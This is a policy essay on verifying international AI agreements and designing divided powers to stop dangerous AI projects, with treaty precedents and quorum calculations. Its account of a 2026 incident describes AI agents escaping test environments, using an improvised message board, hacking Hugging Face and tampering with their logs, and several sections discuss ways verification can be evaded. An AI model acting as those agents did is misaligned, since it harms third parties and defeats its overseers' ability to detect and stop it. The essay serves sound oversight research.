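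Repeating parts of a training run takes less computation than repeating all of it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed this approach in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer saves the model at regular intervals, and the verifier repeats randomly chosen segments. If the developer faked 5 per cent of the segments, repeating 60 segments would give the verifier a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one fake. But chips round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies. Researchers exploited this kind of tolerance in an earlier scheme, Proof-of-Learning, to forge proofs with less computation than honest training requires. Somebody also has to see the segments, or both sides have to trust the computer that repeats them.

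Even a perfect cryptographic proof covers only the training run that the developer declared, and it would remain valid if the developer carried out a second run on hidden chips. Cryptography can therefore replace trust in what a developer claims about a model, but showing that there is no other model requires compute accounting.

### When the verifier becomes the ruler

Every method puts data or keys in somebody's hands, and some of the holders could do much more than verify:

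| Method | Who holds the data or keys | What the holder could do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluator's staff | Leak a developer's methods, or write kinder reports about a favourite |
| Compute accounting | Whoever keeps the register | Find rivals' data centres and decide whose chips look suspicious |
| Chip mechanisms | The chipmaker or a licensing body | Refuse to certify a chip, or switch it off if it needs regular permission to run |
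| Cryptographic proofs | Mainly the developer | Little, unless whoever wrote the software left a flaw that lets false proofs pass |

The most serious danger is in the third row. A chip that only records its work lets its keyholder see what it has done, but a chip that stops without a fresh licence lets its keyholder control everyone's AI. A software update may be enough to turn the first kind into the second. Under Buterin's scheme of weekly signatures, withholding them would at least stop every chip at once, whereas a licence for each customer would let the keyholder choose which customers to cut off.

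Baker, Kulp and colleagues reviewed the options for verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and warned that it needs guardrails against abuse and concentrated power. One guardrail is to collect only what the rule requires. If the rule limits the size of training runs, for example, the system can report whether a run exceeded the limit and keep all other information on the premises. Another is for rivals to build and inspect the devices together, so that neither controls the keys alone.

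A verifier is also a target for theft. METR's website describes two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator working inside several leading developers would be one of the most valuable targets in the industry.

### Two superpowers inspect each other

States have faced these problems for longer than companies, because no government has authority over them. The best case for mutual inspection is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

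Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and sites, and inspectors visited the sites to check it. They watched missiles being destroyed, and could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years and fewer after that. Each country also kept up to 30 inspectors posted day and night outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a legal missile with a first stage much like that of a banned one, so the Americans installed an X-ray scanner at the gate. It imaged only enough of each missile to tell the two apart.

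The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and said American missile-defence launchers in Europe broke the treaty. The treaty had a joint commission for such complaints, but neither side could outvote the other. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

American intelligence found the missile without any inspectors, so detection worked at least in part. But under the treaty, no one could rule on the evidence or make Russia give up the missile. Still, the treaty had kept the two countries' missiles out of Europe for most of three decades, far longer than an AI agreement might need to last. It worked best while both sides wanted it to, as expected in an assurance game.

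The missiles were also much easier to verify than AI. They were large, came out of known factories, and could not be restored once destroyed. With AI, someone may still have a copy of a deleted model on a disk.

### Penalties without a world police

The Montreal Protocol, also from 1987, penalised countries that stayed outside it. It restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs used in refrigerators and aerosols. Members could not import these chemicals from non-members from 1990, or export to them from 1993. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it kept to the protocol's limits. Each member's customs officers enforced the bans at their own border, without a world police force.

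In prisoner's dilemma terms, the loss of trade for countries outside the Montreal Protocol is a penalty that the other players impose together. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, but trade was only part of the reason. Industry had also found substitutes for CFCs, and richer countries paid poorer ones to switch.

Some violations of the Montreal Protocol can be detected from a distance. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more CFC-11, a banned gas, than official figures implied, and others later traced much of the rise in emissions to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. Secret AI training runs, by contrast, release nothing that a monitoring station on another continent could measure.

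Advanced chips are the obvious target for trade limits on AI, because so few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. A club of countries could refuse to sell them to anyone who would not accept inspection. Smaller countries would find it hard to stay outside the club, but the threat would put little extra pressure on China, because the United States already restricts its access to the best chips. The United States could instead offer China chips as a reward for accepting inspection, though China might then use them to catch up.

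### An agency, a treaty or a threat

Proposals for international AI agreements differ mainly in who would act on a breach. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and later proposals have returned to the idea. The IAEA asks countries to declare their nuclear material, then checks their declarations with visits, seals and cameras. If it finds a breach, its board can report the country to the United Nations Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

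The IAEA's record shows that inspection is not always enough. In 1992 its inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared, and its board reported this to the Security Council the next year. The inspectors had done their job, but North Korea still left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agency would face a further difficulty, because it would have to inspect the most powerful countries, whereas the IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that have given up nuclear weapons.

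Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed earlier proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and suggested a treaty that would rely on a network of national AI safety institutes rather than one new agency. The network would oversee audits of models above a computing threshold and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Members would also have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and place it under monitoring. The threshold is that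 low because a hidden cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

The draft also bans research that would make dangerous AI cheaper to train, because better algorithms would let the 16 chips do more. This ban is the hardest part to verify, because inspectors can't count the ideas in researchers' heads as they can count chips. A government that tried to police those ideas would need the sort of intrusive power that many opponents of centralised control fear most.

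*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes deterrence without any agreement. States would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain AI dominance, first with cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, with strikes on its data centres.

| Proposal | Who checks | Who acts on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | International inspectors | Mainly states, if the nuclear model is followed |
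| Scholefield and colleagues | A network of national institutes | The institutes, which can pause development |
| MIRI | A joint technical body and national intelligence | Member states, which could go as far as destroying hardware |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Each state's own intelligence | Each state, by sabotage |

Sabotage needs no common authority, but good verification would make it much safer, because a country that mistakes a hospital's data centre for a secret AI project might start a war over it. Of the other three, the network of institutes comes closest to giving an international body control, because the network would both judge a model and order a pause. Amodei's plan to start with narrow bans is more modest than any of them.

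### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have not agreed to verify anything. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, and kept chip export controls out of the talks. Days later the two governments announced a channel for such warnings and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which differ mainly in whether they call the technology "SI", the term President Trump prefers, or AI.

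In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that for a warning channel to work, the United States and China would each first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on and find technical staff to handle them. As of 17 November, it was not clear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

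Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen two days later. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent as saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither country could easily check that the other was complying, since a weapon with a human in charge may look exactly like one without. On the same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

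The channel may still prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick call could convince Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel carries only what a government chooses to report, so it would not reveal a secret training run.

IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four aims for the "Manchester compact" that Burnham hopes the G20 will sign in November 2027: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. Britain's AI Security Institute was expected to publish draft technical standards before the Miami meeting.

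Few people know what form the compact will take, and it will need American and Chinese consent, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. One person familiar with the talks described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". A coalition without the two leading AI powers could not slow the race, but it could agree on how to test models and build the tools that a later agreement would need. tomsmilton argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that investing in these tools would give Britain diplomatic influence and economic growth. Britain is well placed to do so, since its institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to figures in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

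### Can anyone catch a determined cheat?

Sceptics think AI is poorly suited to verification. A model's weights fit on a few disks, better algorithms make any limit on computing power obsolete, and the most dangerous use of a model may be inside the company that built it. The owner of a data centre also has years to study the safeguards installed there. Their main objection is that the tools are not ready, and a verification system that takes five years to build is little help if the danger arrives in two.

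Harack, Trager and colleagues were more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concluding that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, though they would have to invest heavily in equipment. Baker and colleagues counted six fairly independent verification methods, half of which rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to evade all six at once, and if a secret project had hundreds of staff, any of them might reveal it.

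Supporters can also say that sceptics set the standard too high. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, thought verification was effective if it caught a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. By that standard, inspectors can miss a student with ten chips, but they have to find the 5,000 hidden chips well before the 19 months are up.

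The case for relying on verification is strong for limits on large training runs, where the physical evidence is hard to hide. It is much weaker for rules about what a model can do or how a company uses it, because the evidence is test results and internal records. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement is a rule of the second kind. The timing objection also still applies, and the only way to address it is to start building verification systems.

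### A trial with real cheats

Two developers could find out who is right within about a year, without waiting for a treaty. Each would set aside a data centre and accept a limit on training there. Evaluators would install monitoring devices, count the chips and interview staff. In randomly chosen weeks, a team inside each company would try to break the limit without being caught. The team would have full control of the building and receive a bonus if it succeeded. The evaluators would not know which weeks had been chosen.

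If the evaluators caught all 20 of 20 attempts to cheat, they could be 95 per cent confident that the system missed fewer than 14 per cent of such attempts. To get that figure below 5 per cent, they would need to catch 59 in a row. The trial should also record how many days each detection took and how often the evaluators accused an honest company. During the trial, a second team would try to steal secrets through the monitoring equipment, because no developer will accept a system that leaks.

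A later round would need American and Chinese engineers, each side attacking devices the other had helped design. If the attackers regularly escaped detection for longer than a real training run would take, the sceptics would be right about this generation of tools.

The trial could also measure how much authority the developers still need. After each alarm, the accused company would see the evidence and either accept or dispute it before the organisers revealed whether the alarm was correct. Each company would put down a large deposit beforehand and lose part of it for every proven breach, which would give it a reason to dispute the evidence. If the companies accepted nearly every correct alarm, they could probably manage with an occasional arbitrator. If they disputed half of them, they would need a judge whom both had agreed to obey.

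## Whether divided powers can stop a dangerous project in time

The strongest objection to dividing enforcement powers is that a dangerous AI system might do its damage before a judge has had time to look at the evidence. A single official can order a stop with one phone call, whereas separate bodies have to share what they know, agree on what it means and work out who should act. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 can help test this objection, because OpenAI has published a detailed record of what its staff noticed and when.

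### Fifty-five days at OpenAI

The table draws mainly on the technical report that OpenAI released in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI decided |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission. Around then, an internal team noticed some of this, and saw an agent using an improvised message board. | The tests continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a test of hacking ability | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
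| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken over an internal system | They took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Tests of hacking ability resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because nobody at OpenAI knew |
| 19 July | Another alert came at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face | It blocked the test completely |
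| 25 July | | It stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

Fifty-five days passed between the first warning signs and OpenAI's discovery that its agents had probably attacked another company. OpenAI took about five and a half hours to get from the alert on 19 July to the first stop, by which time the attack had been over for six days. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and the public without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

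OpenAI ran the tests, monitored them, judged the alerts and could have stopped everything without anyone else's consent. Concentrated power still did not guarantee a fast response, because most of the delay came before anyone understood that there was a reason to stop.

The incident also points to risks in dividing power. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. If information can get lost between teams in one company, it can get lost between five separate bodies too. A committee that took another day to decide could also have made things worse, because the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems between the alert on 19 July and the first stop.

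Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that OpenAI saw its models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. Senator Josh Hawley called this reckless and sent the company 16 questions, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). His criticism may be a little harsh on the staff on call on 27 June, who did not know what would follow. But outsiders cannot easily judge their decision. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the decisions made in May and June.

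### Named owners, a supervisor and two clocks

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people lose control of AI by delegating it step by step until nobody is in a position to refuse.

The first is a named owner for every consequential decision. Before acting, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. The public would see a summary, and an outside supervisor would read the rest, including the challengers' names. If things went wrong, reviewers would check whether the owner had answered the warnings in writing. They would not judge the owner by the outcome alone, because people judged that way learn to avoid difficult cases. Under this rule, somebody at OpenAI would have had to sign and explain the decision of 27 June.

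People who challenge a project need protection, as well as a record of their objections. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, for reasons that remain in dispute. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

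The second measure is a supervisor inside each developer, with an employee's access, money from a pooled fund and the authority to stop three things:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a set level of capability;
- letting agents operate outside a test environment.

Existing arrangements don't give outside assessors the power to stop a project. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed up four such assessors in November. The terms thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cover access, publication and redactions, but not stopping a project.

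Normally the supervisor would take a concern to a senior person at the company, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit for each. Even with one-day limits, this could take three days, about as long as the agents needed in July to get from the open internet into Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore also want a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend. They also want the supervisor's decisions not to act recorded and reviewed, because Switzerland's banking regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest power, and the bank collapsed.

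The third measure is to publish how long the developer took to build each new generation of models and how long an independent team took to check it. The developer would also announce in advance which checks it had to complete before moving on to the next generation. Suppose a developer finishes a new generation every 8 weeks, and one team needs 12 weeks to check each. After 48 weeks, the developer has built six generations and the team has finished checking three. These times can't prove that a model is safe, since a long review can still be a bad one, but a growing backlog shows that the checkers are falling behind.

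A company could immediately publish its times and the names of its decision-makers. Giving an outsider the power to stop it would require a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a developer might withdraw from such a contract if stopping were expensive, and they expect lasting oversight to require a law. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in companies publishing this information.

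### What fifty old mechanisms can show

*Who Can Say No?* ends with a list of fifty older mechanisms for stopping or checking people, from football referees and juries to the annual test of British coins. It finds that almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others.

The list is a good place to look for designs because it shows that people in many fields have had similar ideas, but it can't show how well those designs work. The authors chose the examples to illustrate their principles and ranked them by familiarity, so a mechanism that failed and disappeared was unlikely to be included. To estimate how often a stop authority prevents disasters, a researcher would have to find the industries that tried one, including those where it failed, and compare them with similar industries that did not. The authors acknowledge that the examples are not evidence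 that the mechanisms would transfer to AI.

Still, the fastest mechanisms on the list let one person or a fixed rule stop an activity before anyone debates the decision. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops it, and a single "no-go" from a flight controller holds a rocket on the ground. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices move past a preset level. Launching nuclear weapons, by contrast, requires two officers to turn two keys. One person can safely have the power to stop something if others can restart it with little loss.

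### Five bodies and a quorum

Under a quorum rule, a decision takes effect only when a set number of separate bodies agree. Suppose five bodies examine every alarm independently. Each wrongly votes to stop 10 per cent of safe projects and misses 20 per cent of dangerous ones.

If any one body can order a stop, a safe project continues only if all five judge it correctly. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so they wrongly stop the other 41 per cent. A dangerous project continues only if all five miss it, which happens 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent, of the time. If three votes are needed, the chance of wrongly stopping a safe project is the chance that three, four or five bodies make the same mistake:

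10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

The table also shows how long a stop would take if every body eventually voted for it. The calculation assumes that a body takes four hours to vote on average, and that its chance of voting in the next minute is the same however long it has already taken.

| Votes needed | Safe projects stopped | Dangerous projects missed | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
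| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% | 48 minutes |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 3 hours 8 minutes |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% | 5 hours 8 minutes |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% | 9 hours 8 minutes |
| A single body | 10% | 20% | 4 hours |

In this example, requiring three of five bodies to agree to a stop is both faster and more accurate than relying on a single body. All five start work together, and the stop has to wait only for the third-fastest. Dividing power causes long delays when the bodies work one after another or when all of them must agree. The speed advantage also depends on the bodies receiving the evidence together and voting without seeing one another's votes. If each waits for another to vote first, five bodies could easily be slower than one.

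### When five bodies share a weakness

The error rates in the table hold only if the five bodies make mistakes independently. Shared funding, staff or information can undermine that independence.

Suppose one donor funds all five and dislikes stopping projects, and each of the five therefore misses 40 per cent of dangerous projects instead of 20 per cent. If stopping a project takes three votes, together they would miss 32 per cent, up from 5.8 per cent.

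Next, suppose the funding is sound but two of the bodies hire the same contractor to do their tests, and so always vote the same way. The three-vote rule would then miss about 10 per cent of dangerous projects and wrongly stop 2.8 per cent of safe ones, three times as many safe projects as before.

Relying on the same information can be even worse. If all five use logs from the developer, and the logs omit the danger one time in ten, no quorum rule can bring the share of missed dangers below 10 per cent. Under the one-vote rule, the share rises from 0.03 per cent to slightly more than 10 per cent. Logs could easily omit a danger, since OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their message logs.

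The bodies therefore need their own sources of evidence as well as separate offices. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software that could kill astronauts. They suggest that no contributor should provide more than 20 per cent of the money for the body that would judge developers' answers. Four developers could not fund it by themselves under that limit, because at least one would have to pay 25 per cent or more, so investors or taxpayers would have to contribute as well.

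### Emergency powers that end

The Roman Republic sometimes gave one man most of its power in a crisis. One of the two consuls, its annually elected leaders, appointed a dictator to deal with a particular problem, such as an invasion. The consul could not appoint himself. Other officials stayed in their posts under the dictator, who needed the Senate's permission to spend public money. Custom required him to resign when the task was done. Many accounts also mention a six-month limit, though the historical record casts doubt on whether this was a fixed rule.

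The Roman dictatorship worked for about three centuries, then fell out of use for more than a hundred years. When Sulla and later Caesar revived it, the old customs no longer restrained them, and Caesar became dictator for life shortly before his murder in 44 BC. A power that ends only when its holder gives it up is therefore risky. An order to stop an AI project should lapse unless people other than those who issued it vote to renew it.

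The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, writing about terrorism in 2004, proposed making emergency powers steadily harder to renew. A government could act alone for a week or two. It would then need a simple majority in the legislature to continue for two or three months, 60 per cent for the next two months, 70 per cent for the two after that, and 80 per cent from then on. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, so the government could not hide its mistakes from the people whose votes it needed.

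Requiring a larger majority each time a stop is renewed would suit a stop on the whole AI industry, which affects many developers that have done nothing wrong, but it would work much less well for one dangerous model, which may be just as dangerous six months later. If the five bodies needed three votes to renew a stop, then four, then five, and their judgements did not improve, the chance of releasing a dangerous project would rise from 5.8 to 26 and then to 67 per cent. A court should instead decide on the evidence whether to renew a stop on a single model.

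### One way to divide the five powers

An American version could combine these ideas as follows:

| Power | Who would hold it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Write rules** | Congress lists the dangers, and a standards board turns the list into tests | Each rule expires after two years unless Congress renews it |
| **Monitor** | Two teams of evaluators at each developer, whom the court picks by lot | They leave after a year and cannot stop anything themselves |
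| **Judge** | A court with its own technical advisers | It hears appeals against a stop within seven days and rules within 30 |
| **Penalise** | A federal agency | It can fine a developer only after the court has found a breach |
| **Stop** | Duty officers at five separate bodies | Two votes stop a project for 72 hours and three for 30 days, after which only the court can prolong the stop |

The five officers might work for CAISI (the government's AI testing centre), a national laboratory, a state regulator, a university and a non-profit evaluator. A levy on developers and some public money would fund the system. The law would fix each body's share for five years, so neither a company nor a president could cut the funding of a body they disliked. Officers would serve three-year terms, and only the court could dismiss them early, for misconduct. The system would end after five years unless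 Congress renewed it.

Stopping the entire industry would take three votes and last a week. After that, Congress would have to approve it under Ackerman's rising majorities.

### A true alarm, a false alarm and a capture

If an evaluator notices at two in the morning that agents have escaped a test environment, she sends the evidence to all five officers. At the error rates above, there is a 99.3 per cent chance that at least two vote to stop the project. If all five agree, the second vote arrives on average just before four. The developer's engineers then shut the project down, and the officers have three days to gather better evidence before deciding on a longer stop.

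The same system might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if it had received the alert of 27 June, which would have given it two weeks to act. But OpenAI's responders saw that alert and thought the test could continue, and outsiders might have agreed with them.

False alarms could be common. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 alleged incidents of lost control. If evaluators raised 80 alarms in a year over safe projects, officers using the two-vote rule would order six or seven short stops. Under a one-vote rule they would order 33, which is why the design requires two votes. Long stops would be much rarer, at about two every three years. A 72-hour stop on 100,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each would waste about $22 million. Ackerman wanted governments to compensate innocent people they detained in an emergency, and the levy could similarly compensate developers.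 The money should not come from the officers' budgets, because they might then hesitate to order a stop.

Suppose a president gains control of the officers at CAISI and the national laboratory, both of which depend on the federal government, and those two officers always vote to protect a favoured company. A short stop would then need votes from two of the other three officers, and those votes would be lacking for 10 per cent of dangerous projects. A long stop would need all three votes, which would be lacking for 49 per cent.

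The two could do even more damage to a rival company. They could impose a 72-hour stop whenever they liked, and a single honest mistake by the others, which would happen 27 per cent of the time, would let them extend it to 30 days. The president would then be in the position of the doorkeeper in Pettit's argument.

The design therefore needs two more rules. No more than one officer may come from the federal government, and nobody may order a second short stop on the same evidence. If only one officer is captured, the chance of a wrongful 30-day stop falls from 27 per cent to about 5 per cent, and appeals would correct some of those wrongful stops. The design would offer little protection if one person controlled three of the officers, and a president who also controlled the court would have close to centralised control.

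There are other dangers that this design cannot handle:

- It is too slow for a system that does irreversible harm within an hour. Such a system needs automatic cut-offs, or permission before it runs at all.
- It depends on somebody raising an alarm, so it does nothing about a secret project.
- It cannot compel a foreign developer.
- An order to stop achieves little once a model has copied itself elsewhere or its weights are public.
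- A developer that owns its data centres could simply refuse, and the government would have to cut the power or send in officers.

A single national authority would have most of these problems too. It could be faster mainly at choosing between conflicting interpretations of the same evidence.

### Drills that would show whether it is fast enough

The error rates and waiting times in these examples are assumptions, and drills could replace them with measurements. An outside team would plant staged alarms at random hours, including weekends, since the attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Some alarms would represent real dangers and others harmless faults, and the officers would not know which was which. The team would time four steps:

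1. from the first sign to someone recognising it;
2. from recognition to all five officers having the evidence;
3. from then to the second vote;
4. from the order to the last process shutting down.

A system that regularly took more than three days to complete the four steps would have been too slow for the July agents, and more capable agents will probably need less time. The team should set a tighter target before each round of drills, based on how quickly the newest models can do harm in tests.

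Drills would also show whether the five bodies make mistakes independently. If each independently misses 20 per cent of dangers, three or more should miss the same one in about 3 of every 50 drills with a real danger. If this happened in 10 of the 50, the bodies would probably be sharing a contractor, a data source or a way of thinking. All five should miss the same danger only about once in 3,100 such drills, so even one case would suggest that their mistakes are linked.

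Only real incidents can show whether officers will stop a powerful company's most valuable project, and whether the company will obey. If officers recognised a danger immediately but the harm occurred while they were still collecting votes, that would be good evidence for letting one person order the first stop. If they had the evidence for weeks but did not understand it, as happened at OpenAI, giving one person more power would not have helped.
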